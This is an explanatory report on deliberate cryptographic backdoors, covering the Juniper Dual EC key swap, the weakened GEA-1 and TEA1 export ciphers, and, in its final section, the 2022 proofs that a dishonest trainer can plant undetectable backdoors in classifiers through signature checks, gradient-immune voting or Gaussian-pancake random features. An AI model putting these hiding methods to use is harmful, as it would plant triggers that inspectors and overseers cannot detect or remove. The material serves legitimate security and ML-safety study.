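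Checkoway and colleagues tested this on a NetScreen device they had bought. They installed a Q for which they knew the key, set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one from its own recorded packets. In the older version of the connection protocol, though not the newer one, a strong shared password still protects the traffic because the attacker has to guess it as well. The researchers used a password they knew.

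All of these changes except the queue were essential to the attack, and as far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made them all in one release, which looks suspicious. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier draft of the same research, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues measured Dual EC at about 125 times slower than X9.31, and they knew of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. But there are innocent explanations. X9.31 needs 8 + 24 = 32 bytes of seed material, so a programmer might have used 32 bytes throughout, and storing ready-made nonces makes sense when the generator is slow. The counter could be an ordinary mistake. Juniper's code history, bug reports and emails might settle the question, but the company has not released them.

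### Why nobody noticed the new constant

The intruders' version first reached customers in August and September 2012. Judging by the patches Juniper later issued, the intruders had changed only the x-coordinate of Q and the stored answer to a self-test. In that test, the device runs Dual EC on a fixed input and compares the result with the stored answer. Changing Q changes the result, so the test would have failed if the intruders had not updated the answer too.

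The attackers only had to replace Q with one whose key they knew, because the 2008 release already sent out raw output in pieces of a convenient size.

No test of the firewall's output could have revealed the switch. A Q derived from a secret key looks like a random one, and the numbers it generates look equally random to anyone without the key. An observer could at most have learned that a device was running Juniper's Dual EC, because a separate bug kept the 1st and 31st bytes of every nonce from being zero. The bug had this effect with both Juniper's Q and the intruders' Q. In a truly random nonce, each byte is zero once in 256 times, so the chance of seeing about 590 such nonces with no zero in either position is only 1 per cent.

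An accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS based on X9.31 and failed to notice that X9.31 never ran.

Someone reading the code could have spotted the change only if they knew what Q was supposed to be. Juniper had described its constants as "self-generated" and published no rule for deriving them. If Juniper had used a verifiable constant, anyone could have checked each new release and seen that the value no longer matched. Even NIST's suspect Q would have been easier to check, because it was printed in the standard. When Juniper reassured customers in October 2013 that it used its own Q, its firewalls had been shipping with the intruders' Q for over a year.

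Bloomberg reports that Juniper investigated a break-in in 2012 and found that hackers had stolen a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper believed this was a theft of trade secrets. The hackers came back soon afterwards, reached the server where the company prepared new releases and changed the code there. Bloomberg based this account on two people involved in the later investigation and an internal document it saw.

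### Disclosure and a doubtful repair

On 17 December 2015 Juniper's chief information officer announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, and urged customers to update at once (Worrall 2015, *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*). He gave almost no technical detail, so outsiders compared the old firmware with the new. According to ImperialViolet, by the next day Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, a researcher who later worked with Checkoway, had posted the error message "EC PRNG KAT failure". "EC PRNG" suggested an elliptic-curve random-number generator, which in turn suggested Dual EC.

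This comparison was easy because the two versions differed so little. Comparing two versions of a retrained model would be much less informative, because training may have changed most of the weights.

Juniper's patch restored the original Q but kept Dual EC and the faulty counter, so if anyone held the key to the original Q, the patch restored their access. In January, Worrall (2016) insisted in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products* that the patched versions were safe, "notwithstanding issues with" X9.31, but promised to replace both generators in the first half of the year. Menn (2016) reported in *Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency* that the promise came a day after cryptographers presented the 2008 changes at a Stanford conference.

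Anyone with the intruders' key can still decrypt vulnerable connections recorded between 2012 and the patch. Juniper's advisory, quoted in the CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015), warned that there was no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the flaw. No victims other than Juniper were publicly known by the time of Bloomberg's report.

### Who asked for Dual EC, and who changed it

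Juniper has acknowledged that it added Dual EC for a customer. Reuters saw a 2016 message in which the company told a security researcher, Andy Isaacson, that the algorithm was a "customer requirement". Members of Congress say Juniper told them much the same but would not name the customer (CyberScoop, *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*).

Bloomberg identified the customer as the Defense Department, the NSA's parent agency. It reported that the department made Dual EC a condition of certain future contracts, and that Juniper agreed even though its engineers knew some experts suspected a backdoor. Bloomberg's anonymous sources were a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees who took part in the decision or heard about it from those who did. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

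The report is plausible, but it doesn't explain the choice of Q. If the Pentagon wanted Dual EC so that the NSA could eavesdrop, a Q that Juniper had generated honestly would have prevented that. If the Pentagon only wanted products to follow federal standards, Juniper's Q was a strange way to comply, because NIST required certified products to use the points supplied in the standard. Juniper never sought certification for its version of Dual EC. The NSA may have supplied Juniper's Q as well as the standard's, or Juniper's engineers may have distrusted the standard's Q and made their own in good faith. No public evidence shows which happened, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone ever had a key to Juniper's Q.

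The strongest statement on the record about the intrusion is a letter from Juniper Networks (2020) to Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He and 15 other members of Congress had asked how Dual EC got into the firewalls and who had changed the key. Juniper's general counsel replied that the company believed the attacker was a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", which had bypassed the measures protecting the source code and had been able to review and change it. He did not name the country or explain how Juniper had made its Q. Reuters reports that in other responses to the lawmakers that July, Juniper said it had never investigated why it installed Dual EC.

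Other accounts point to China. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters in 2020 that investigators had blamed the Chinese government, but would not describe the evidence. Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to that government, citing the two people and internal document mentioned earlier. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence. Several news organisations heard the same conclusion, which makes it more likely that Juniper's investigators reached it, but outsiders cannot judge whether they were right. Some details also conflict. Bloomberg dates a second backdoor, a secret administrator password, to 2014, whereas Checkoway and colleagues trace it to a version released in April 2013.

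The NSA may have done its own review of the Juniper incident. Wyden's spokesman, Keith Chu, told Reuters that the agency had informed the senator's staff in 2018 of a "lessons learned" report on Juniper and other incidents, and that it "now asserts that it cannot locate this document". The NSA declined to comment, so Wyden's office is the only source for both claims.

### Three ways to lose an exclusive backdoor

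Outsiders can end an agency's exclusive hold on a backdoor in three ways, and the mathematics of Dual EC stops only one of them.

| What happens | What the outsider needs | Does the mathematics prevent it? | Who can read new traffic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is stolen | A copy of d | No | The owner and the thief |
| The key is computed | A feasible way to get d from P and Q | Yes, as far as anyone publicly knows | The owner and whoever computed it |
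| The constant is replaced | The ability to change the product's code | No | Only the intruder |

Debates over government access to encryption have mostly been about theft, and about how an agency could guard its keys. Juniper's intruders had no need of the old key, whoever held it. They swapped the lock, and the discrete logarithm problem that would have kept them from computing the original d then kept everyone else from computing theirs. After December 2015 the whole world could read their Q in the old firmware, and it was still no use to anybody else. (That they know its key is an inference, though it is hard to see why else they would have changed it.)

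Juniper argued in its letter that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. Matthew Green, who worked on the research with Checkoway, told CyberScoop that this was technically true, since the hackers did not use the algorithm to break in, but that it missed the point. The hackers used their access to modify Dual EC for spying.

Dual EC gave the intruders a better backdoor than they could easily have built without it, although anyone able to rewrite a firewall's code can plant a backdoor of some kind. The administrator password, which did not depend on Dual EC, was much worse for them. It let in anyone who knew it, left a small record of each login unless the user deleted it, and was public within days of Juniper's announcement. To get silent, exclusive decryption without Dual EC, the intruders would have had to make far more invasive changes, which an engineer would have been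 more likely to notice. Cryptography Engineering makes the same point about government backdoors in general, arguing that whoever takes one over finds the hard work already done.

Preventing replacement requires controlling who can alter the code and checking what ships. The same applies to a trained model, because an intruder with access to the file can edit its weights. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates it. In Juniper's case, an owner who regularly used the original key would have had one warning, because the key would have stopped working on every firewall that installed the 2012 update. If anyone noticed, they either kept quiet for three years or told Juniper privately.

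## GEA-1 and TEA1: ciphers weakened to meet export rules

GEA-1 and TEA1 are ciphers from the 1990s that are far weaker than the length of their keys suggests. GEA-1 encrypted internet traffic on second-generation (2G) mobile phones. TEA1 still encrypts radio traffic for railways, power grids and some police forces. Both came from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which kept the specifications secret. Anyone who reads the specifications can break these ciphers, whereas exploiting Dual EC's weakness requires knowing the number d.

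### How GEA-1 shrinks its key

ETSI's group of cryptographers, SAGE, designed GEA-1 in 1998 for GPRS, the data service of 2G phones. Most internet traffic had no encryption of its own in the early 2000s, so GEA-1 was often the only encryption protecting it over the air.

The cipher turns the key into a long run of bits, the keystream, and combines this with the data by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, set out how it makes the keystream:

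1. It scrambles the 64-bit key and a public value into a new 64-bit number, S.
2. It feeds S into three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. A takes in S from the first bit, B starts 16 bits further along, and C starts 32 bits further along. B and C wrap round to the beginning.
3. Each register generates its own stream of bits, and the cipher XORs the three streams together.

A and C have only 2⁴⁰ joint starting states because of a property called rank. Together they hold 31 + 33 = 64 bits, enough for about 2⁶⁴ states.

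In step 2, every bit in a register is the XOR of certain bits of S. For example, a tiny cipher might compute three bits from inputs a and b: a, b, and a XOR b. The first two bits determine the third, so only four of the eight possible values occur. The rank is the number of independent bits, which here is 2. In GEA-1, A has rank 31 and C has rank 33, the highest possible for each. Together they have rank 40 instead of 64, so 24 of their 64 bits are redundant. An engineer would not have found this by checking each register separately or by checking all three together, since the joint rank of all three is the full 64.

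An eavesdropper can exploit this by searching for B separately from A and C. They first need 64 bits of keystream, which they can get from a packet whose contents they partly know. They compute the stream for each of B's 2³² states and store the results in a table. Then, for each of the 2⁴⁰ joint states of A and C, they XOR A's and C's streams with the known keystream. When the joint state is correct, the result is B's stream, which is in the table, and the three states together give the key.

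The attack, published in 2021, takes 2⁴⁰ evaluations of the cipher (about 1.1 trillion) and 44.5 GiB of memory. Trying every 64-bit key would take 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many evaluations. Beierle and colleagues put the running time at two and a half hours on a modern laptop and think the attack was also practical in the 2000s. Few people had that much memory then, but in 2022 two other cryptographers, Amzaleg and Dinur, reduced the requirement to 4 megabytes, partly by using 8 bits of information that B shares with A and C.

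### Evidence of intent

To test whether the low rank could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random designs of the same type and measured the rank of each. The lowest rank was 55. The same attack on that design would take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as much computation as breaking GEA-1, or more than nine years on the same laptop.

The million designs are a better guide than pure calculation to what rank an honest designer might get by bad luck, because they share GEA-1's structure. The link between S and the two registers can be written as a 64 by 64 grid of zeros and ones. If a coin toss decided each entry, the grid would have rank 40 about once in 10¹⁷³ tries. But by the same formula, rank 55 should turn up only about once in 7 × 10²³ tries, and it turned up among the million designs. Designs of this type evidently lose rank far more often than random grids do, because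 a few simple rules fix all the entries.

None of the million designs had a rank below 55, so the chance of a rank that low is probably no more than a few in a million. The experiment does not give exact odds for rank 40. CASA (2021), the research cluster in Bochum that announced the result, compares the odds to getting all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, which is about 1 in 200 trillion. A million trials cannot directly measure odds that small, so the comparison must rest on extrapolation.

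Even a probability of a few in a million is strong evidence that the weakness was deliberate, and export rules gave the designers a motive. According to Beierle and colleagues, the design document required that the algorithm "should be generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". From 1998, France allowed the export of cryptography with 40-bit security, which is the level a rank of 40 provides.

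GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, is also weak, but it shows no unexpected loss of rank, and Beierle and colleagues attribute its weakness to poor design. The best attack they found needs 12,800 bits of known keystream and about four months on a server. This kind of comparison would be much harder with a trained model, because investigators can generate a register design almost instantly but would have to train every honest network they wanted to compare.

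### TEA1: from 80 bits to 32

ETSI issued the TETRA radio standard in 1995, and police and emergency services in more than 100 countries now use it. It offers different ciphers to different customers. European emergency services get TEA2, and those in countries friendly to the EU can get TEA3. Police and armies elsewhere, such as those in Iran, can get only TEA1, according to Kim Zetter's *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* (2025). Pipelines, railways and electricity grids also use TEA1, including some in the United States. Philips Crypto, a company in Eindhoven, developed TEA1 for SAGE in 1996 and 1997, according to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*.

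All these ciphers take an 80-bit (ten-byte) key. TEA1 feeds the key one byte at a time into a four-byte register, mixing each byte with the register's contents and passing the result through a lookup table. Every byte of the key affects the final contents, so a customer who changed any single byte would see different output and have no reason for suspicion. But the cipher doesn't use the original key after this step, so there are only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) effectively different keys, each equivalent to 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) of the 80-bit keys.

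Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, made this public in *All cops are broadcasting*. ETSI gave the algorithms only to approved manufacturers, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement and protect their products against reverse engineering. The researchers bought an ordinary Motorola radio, which stored the ciphers in encrypted form and decrypted them only inside a protected part of its chip. They took control of the radio's processors through software flaws, then worked out the decryption key from tiny differences in how long the chip took to respond.

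Once researchers had the TEA1 algorithm, they could try all 2³² short keys in about 52 seconds on one graphics card. At the same speed, trying all 2⁸⁰ keys would take about 460 million years. An attacker can recognise the right key because TETRA networks send some control messages four times, and only the right key decrypts all four copies to the same text.

A short key decrypts only one radio channel, because TETRA first mixes the full key with public information about the channel. But short keys from three channels are enough to identify the full 80-bit key, which works across the whole network. This step took the researchers another 7 minutes. Operators of one common type of TETRA network should change the full key every few weeks. Many never do, according to Alich, Askeland and colleagues in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

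An attacker with the key may also be able to send false messages, because TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions (Hackaday, *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios*, 2023). Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's committee for TETRA, doubted in 2023 that someone who could read the traffic could also issue commands to a railway or a pipeline. Bokslag (2025) announced a demonstration of such an attack on the kind of network that controls industrial equipment.

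### ETSI's defence

On the day Midnight Blue announced its findings, ETSI (2023) replied that it had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies, and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. It did not consider this a backdoor. Murgatroyd defended the decision at more length in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said TEA1 has an 80-bit key, but "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable." ETSI would have preferred a stronger cipher.

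Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reports that Midnight Blue tested this by running its attack on a 1998 Toshiba laptop with Windows 95, and found a key in 12.5 hours. An intelligence agency of the time would have had much faster machines.

Cees Jansen, one of TEA1's developers, objects to the word "backdoor" for a different reason. He told Crypto Museum that ETSI required the reduction and that it was plainly visible in the specification, not hidden in a complicated table, so every manufacturer must have known about it. That is a fair point about the manufacturers, and an ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that they could have advised their customers. But the customers could not read the specification. When Zetter asked why ETSI had not told people the effective key length, Murgatroyd replied that the algorithms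 were private.

Export law explains why TEA1 is weak, but not why ETSI presented it as an 80-bit cipher. Alich and colleagues point out that an openly 32-bit key would also have complied. The web protocol TLS, for example, once had 40-bit options with "export" in their names. ETSI may have wanted all its TETRA ciphers to have the same key length so that radios could handle keys in the same way, but it could still have published TEA1's effective length. In Dark Reading's *ETSI Dismisses Claims of 'Backdoor' Vulnerabilities in TETRA Standard*, Bokslag said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever advertised TEA1 as weaker than the others.

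TEA1 was deliberately weakened, and the weakness was a backdoor as long as the reduction step stayed secret. The same is true of GEA-1. If ETSI had disclosed the short keys, both would have been just weak ciphers, and customers could have added protection or bought something else.

It is less clear who asked for the weakness. Techzine's *‘Dutch government insisted on backdoor in TETRA system’* reports that Gert Roelofsen, who led the group responsible for TETRA's security, said the Dutch government had imposed it. Murgatroyd told Zetter that some members of SAGE at the time worked for governments, and that the working group behind the rest of the standard learned of the reduction only when it received the finished algorithm. Neither man described a plan to eavesdrop on particular users. But governments restrict the export of strong encryption largely so that they can still read foreign traffic,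 so it is hard to separate a genuine export requirement from a wish to eavesdrop.

### Who else knew

In 2006 the Italian defence group Finmeccanica sought American approval to sell two TETRA systems to the Iranian police. According to a US diplomatic cable from that June, reproduced by Scoop, the company said its subsidiary Selex already supplied similar equipment to Iran's interior ministry. In another leaked cable, the US Embassy in Rome recorded that a company representative named Pirozzi argued for the sale on the grounds that the encryption, at "less than 40-bits", was below the level considered for military use.

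The name TEA1 does not appear in the surviving text, but the description fits it and no other TETRA cipher then on offer to Iran. So at least one supplier was using the cipher's weakness as a selling point with American officials 17 years before the public learned of it.

Other people could have learned of the flaw in TEA1 from the manufacturers. *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, a set of slides by Meijer (2023), lists the many companies that had access to the algorithms and the mergers that spread them further, including sales to Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. Meijer thinks the most capable adversaries probably got the specifications from local manufacturers or by theft. Researchers in Bochum had also obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and spotted the same flaw, but did not plan to publish it.

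Nobody has shown publicly that anyone used the weakness against a real network. ETSI said in 2023 that it knew of no such case, but eavesdropping leaves no trace because it only requires receiving radio signals. Midnight Blue says there are some indications that spies have targeted TETRA systems, though it has no hard evidence that they used this flaw.

### A second shortened key, in the recommended remedy

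In 2023, ETSI and Midnight Blue advised TEA1's users to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that encrypts a message in the sender's radio and decrypts it only in the recipient's. Midnight Blue then extracted one such product from a radio made by the British company Sepura and announced its findings in August 2025.

The product's layer offers several algorithms, each with an identification number. Number 135 uses AES-128, a respected public cipher with a 128-bit key, but first cuts the key to 56 bits, as iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports. Breaking 56 bits takes far more work than breaking TEA1. At the speed of the TEA1 test, a single graphics card would need about 28 years to try every key, though a thousand cards would need only ten days. (AES would run at a different speed, so this is only a rough guide.)

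Alich and colleagues found that two other TETRA ciphers, TEA4 and the newer TEA7, also have an effective key of 56 bits.

| Cipher | Nominal key (bits) | Effective strength (bits) | Reduction in the attacker's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 | 40 | 2²⁴, about 17 million times |
| TEA1 | 80 | 32 | 2⁴⁸, about 281 trillion times |
| TEA4 | 80 | 56 | 2²⁴, about 17 million times |
| TEA7 | 192 | 56 | 2¹³⁶, about 9 × 10⁴⁰ times |
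| End-to-end algorithm 135 | 128 | 56 | 2⁷², about 5 × 10²¹ times |

ETSI told Zetter that an industry body, The Critical Communications Association, produced the end-to-end layer, not ETSI. Not every radio with end-to-end encryption uses algorithm 135, and other manufacturers' products may differ. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports the researchers' advice to check for the weakened variant.

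### What secrecy bought

Because the ciphers were secret, the public did not learn of GEA-1's weakness for 23 years or TEA1's for about 26. Governments had time to exploit the weaknesses if they wanted to, but anyone else who found them could have done the same. Customers did not know to object while there was still time to choose another cipher. By the time outsiders published TEA1, manufacturers had built it into equipment around the world.

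Once the researchers had the text, they could see the reduction in a few lines of code. Meijer and colleagues say nobody can repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios. An operator who wants a different cipher has to update or replace every device, and cannot securely run the old and new ciphers side by side. Phones were supposed to drop GEA-1 in 2013, but the team behind the 2021 attack still found it in models such as the iPhone 8 and the Galaxy S9. By then most phones used 4G and most traffic had its own encryption, so CASA saw no serious remaining threat to users.

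Both ciphers can also endanger people who use stronger ones. An attacker can record a phone's traffic under the stronger cipher GEA-3, later trick the phone into using GEA-1 with the same key, and recover that key. iTnews describes a similar problem on TETRA networks that support both TEA1 and TEA3, where breaking the TEA1 key can expose the TEA3 traffic.

ETSI initially kept its replacement ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, secret too. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended this. In November 2023, within months of Midnight Blue's disclosure, ETSI announced that its committee had agreed to publish all the ciphers that TETRA uses over the air (ETSI, 2023). It published them the following year. Its documents now give the effective key length of TEA7, information that customers never had for TEA1.

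Publication also let outsiders examine TEA3, which had already aroused suspicion. Its lookup table contains one value twice and omits another, and a cryptographer told Zetter in 2023 that this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted an attack within a year. Alich and colleagues tried other tables and found little effect on how soon the key register repeats itself. However, they found that this 80-bit register splits into two 40-bit halves, so it repeats after roughly 2⁴⁰ steps instead of a possible 2⁸⁰. That looks like another planted weakness. It would expose about three-quarters of all keys to an attack faster than trying every key if the public value that TEA3 mixes with the key were at least 32 bits long, but that value is only 29 bits long, and they found no practical attack.

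## The 2022 proof that a classifier can hide an undetectable backdoor

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that is harder to find than the weakness in TEA1, which researchers could see in a few lines of code once they had the specification. They described two methods. The first works for any classifier and hides the backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. The second works only for simple networks, but hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. Both proofs assume, as most modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve.

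Before the 2022 proof, researchers showed that a backdoor was well hidden by getting it past existing detection methods, and somebody would then publish a better method. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers behind the proof, told Quanta Magazine that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that seemed to work but had no theory to prove it.

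### What the definition requires

The formal set-up uses the three procedures from the bank example. Train returns a classifier without a backdoor, h, while Backdoor returns a doctored one, h̃, and a key. Activate uses the key to turn any input x into an x′ that lies within a set distance, γ, of x and that h̃ classifies the opposite way from x.

Train and Backdoor also take a number n, the security parameter, which works like the length of an encryption key. The trainer's and the inspector's computing time can each grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Raising n makes the backdoor somewhat slower to plant and far harder to find.

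Suppose an inspector has a test, A, that examines a model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every feasible test, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A test that accuses 30 per cent of doctored models must then accuse almost exactly 30 per cent of honest ones too. For black-box undetectability, A can only query the model. For white-box undetectability, A gets the full list of weights.

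A doctored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would tell them apart. The inputs that set off the backdoor must also be extremely rare in ordinary data. The definition refers to a particular training method, Train, so a model can be indistinguishable from the models one method produces but easy to distinguish from those another produces.

A separate property, non-replicability, concerns whether outsiders can copy the backdoor after seeing it used. Its definition compares two outsiders who both have a copy of the bank's loan classifier. One of them can also send Snoogle, the dishonest trainer, as many applications as they like and see the "cleaned" versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if this outsider is at most negligibly better than the other at finding a new pair of nearby applications with different outcomes. (Handing back one of Snoogle's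 cleaned applications doesn't count.) The definition uses a comparison because a classifier may have natural adversarial examples that either outsider could find.

### A checksum in the last digits

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a crude backdoor. In one version, Snoogle sorts the numbers in an application into n groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each. It then adds a routine to the classifier that sums the last digits in each group. If every sum is odd or even as chosen, the routine outputs the answer set by one further digit. Otherwise the original classifier decides.

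With three groups, the pattern might be odd, even, even. Suppose the last digits of an application are 4, 7, 2 in the first group, 3, 8 in the second and 6, 1, 5 in the third. The sums are 13, 11 and 12, so only the second group doesn't fit the pattern. Changing its 8 to a 9 makes that sum 12, and the application now matches.

Snoogle needs to change at most one digit in each group, plus the digit that specifies the desired answer. A random application matches three groups one time in eight, but 128 groups only about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries, so the bank's tests will not hit the pattern by chance.

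The checksum has two faults. Anyone who reads the code can see the pattern, and anyone who knows how the numbers are grouped can work out the whole pattern from a single cleaned application, so the first customer could set up a rival service.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature removes the second fault. Software companies use signatures to prove that an update comes from them. The signer generates a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk. Sign(sk, m) produces a signature σ for a message m, and Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts or rejects it. In a secure scheme, someone who has vk and has seen signatures on any number of messages cannot feasibly produce a new valid signature.

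Snoogle treats each application as a string of bits in three parts: w, which is nearly all of it, a single bit y, and a final block σ of n bits. In practice y and σ would occupy the least significant digits, where changes matter least. The doctored classifier works as follows:

- If Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, answer (−1)^y, which is +1 (approve) when y = 0 and −1 (refuse) when y = 1.
- Otherwise, answer h(w, y, σ), exactly as the honest classifier would.

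The backdoor key is sk. To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the final block. This changes at most n + 1 bits.

The input needs room for the signature. Common schemes produce signatures of 512 bits, far more than the spare digits of a short loan form could hold. A colour photograph of a million pixels has 3 million least significant bits, so image classifiers suit this backdoor much better. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* points out that the signature check can run beside an existing classifier without any retraining, whereas most other backdoors need a new round of training for each model.

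The honest and doctored classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without sk would mean forging a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. The bank can therefore run as many tests as its computers allow and will never see the two models disagree. This is true even if the bank has the code of h̃, because the code contains the verification key but not sk.

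The proof relies on a weak cryptographic assumption. It uses secure digital signatures, which exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography also depends on one-way functions.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor is non-replicable by showing that Snoogle's examples give an outsider nothing they could not make themselves. An outsider with no examples can replace vk in the doctored model with their own verification key, then use the matching signing key to clean as many applications as they like. If studying these cleaned applications leads them to a new adversarial pair, that pair cannot depend on a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery. It must come from a weakness in the underlying classifier, so it also works on Snoogle's original model, and the outsider has found it without Snoogle's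 help.

In the bank example, each cleaned application works only for the customer who bought it. The signature covers the rest of the application, so it would not be valid in another customer's application.

### A check that a reader would notice

The signature backdoor is not white-box undetectable. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, points out that someone with the weights could inspect the verification circuit directly. An honest loan classifier would not need to verify signatures. An engineer who found the check could see which part of the input it reads and disable the backdoor by overwriting those digits.

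A trainer could try to disguise the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use a lattice-based signature scheme to build it as a four-layer network, which would look less out of place inside a large model. They could not prove that the network would look like the product of ordinary training. One of the colleagues, Or Zamir, suggested to Quanta Magazine that program obfuscation, which makes code unintelligible without changing what it does, might one day hide the check. The result could still look suspicious, but the trainer would have plausible deniability.

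Training the model a little further on the bank's own data often won't remove the backdoor. Ordinary inputs never contain a valid signature, so this training provides no signal that would alter the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The trainer combines three copies of the network and adds a final step that takes a majority vote. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the output. Changing any one weight can alter at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

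A client could easily notice this trick, however, because none of the model's weights would change even after a day of training.

### Changing only the random numbers

The second construction adds nothing to the model. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for a slower kind of classifier. The trainer builds one in three steps:

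1. For each of m "features", draw a list of random numbers, gᵢ, with one number for each of the d numbers in the input. Also draw a random offset, bᵢ, between 0 and 1.
2. For an input x, multiply each number in x by the matching number in gᵢ and add up the results. This sum is written ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. The feature is cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).
3. Use the training data to learn a weight wᵢ for each feature. The classifier approves the loan if the weighted total of the features is positive.

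Training sets only the weights in step 3 and leaves the random numbers from step 1 unchanged. Snoogle plants the backdoor in those random numbers. It first picks a secret list of numbers, s, as the backdoor key. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 7.5.

To use the backdoor, Snoogle adds s to the input. Each feature is the cosine of 2π times a quantity, so it repeats when that quantity rises by 1 and changes sign when the quantity rises by a half. Adding s changes the quantity in every feature by a whole number plus a half, so every feature changes sign. The weighted total then changes sign too, which flips the decision.

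A network with two features is small enough to check by hand. Let s = (2, −1), g₁ = (0.5, 0.5) and g₂ = (−0.3, 0.9), with both offsets zero and learned weights 1 and −1. Then ⟨g₁, s⟩ = 0.5 and ⟨g₂, s⟩ = −1.5, as required.

| | Input x = (0.4, 0.2) | Input x + s = (2.4, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨g₁, input⟩ | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| First feature | −0.309 | 0.309 |
| ⟨g₂, input⟩ | 0.06 | −1.44 |
| Second feature | 0.930 | −0.930 |
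| Weighted total | −1.239 | 1.239 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The construction works with any routine for learning the final weights, including those designed to resist adversarial examples. The proof requires that no input's total be extremely close to zero, because a small error in the halves could then prevent the flip.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the construction with standard Python libraries. Its main test used 64 input numbers, 1,200 features and a key that altered ten of the inputs. The backdoored model was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. The key flipped 87 per cent of decisions when each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ was within about 0.1 of a half, and at least 99.8 per cent when each was within 0.001.

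None of six standard statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one. This is weak evidence that no test could, because none of the six was designed to detect the pattern that the key creates.

### Why the random numbers look honest

Each gᵢ is a list of d numbers, so it is also a point in d-dimensional space. In an honest network, the points follow a Gaussian distribution, which forms a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Snoogle's points form a similar cloud, but it is split into thin parallel layers because only certain positions along the direction of s give a whole number plus a half. Cryptographers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes.

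The layers look like stripes when seen edge-on, but from almost any other angle they overlap and the cloud looks smooth. They also barely affect the cloud's overall shape because they are so close together, about 0.16 of a standard deviation apart for a key like the one in Collins and colleagues' main test. An inspector has to find the right angle, and the number of angles worth trying grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

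The proof that the backdoor is undetectable uses a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many random points, each with a number between 0 and 1 attached, and must decide whether the numbers are random or were calculated using a secret direction. To calculate them, someone measures how far each point lies along that direction in small units, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and adds a small random error. Gaussian pancakes are the points left after discarding every point whose number is not close to a half.

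Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that CLWE is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, such as the corners of floor tiles, that can all be reached by adding whole-number multiples of a few starting arrows. If the arrows are long and nearly parallel, it can be hard to find the shortest step from one grid point to another. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a feasible method in many hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer. Designers of post-quantum encryption rely on that difficulty.

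An inspector who could reliably detect Snoogle's backdoor could also distinguish Gaussian pancakes from ordinary Gaussian samples. That would be enough to solve CLWE, and therefore to solve the lattice problems on a quantum computer. So if those lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

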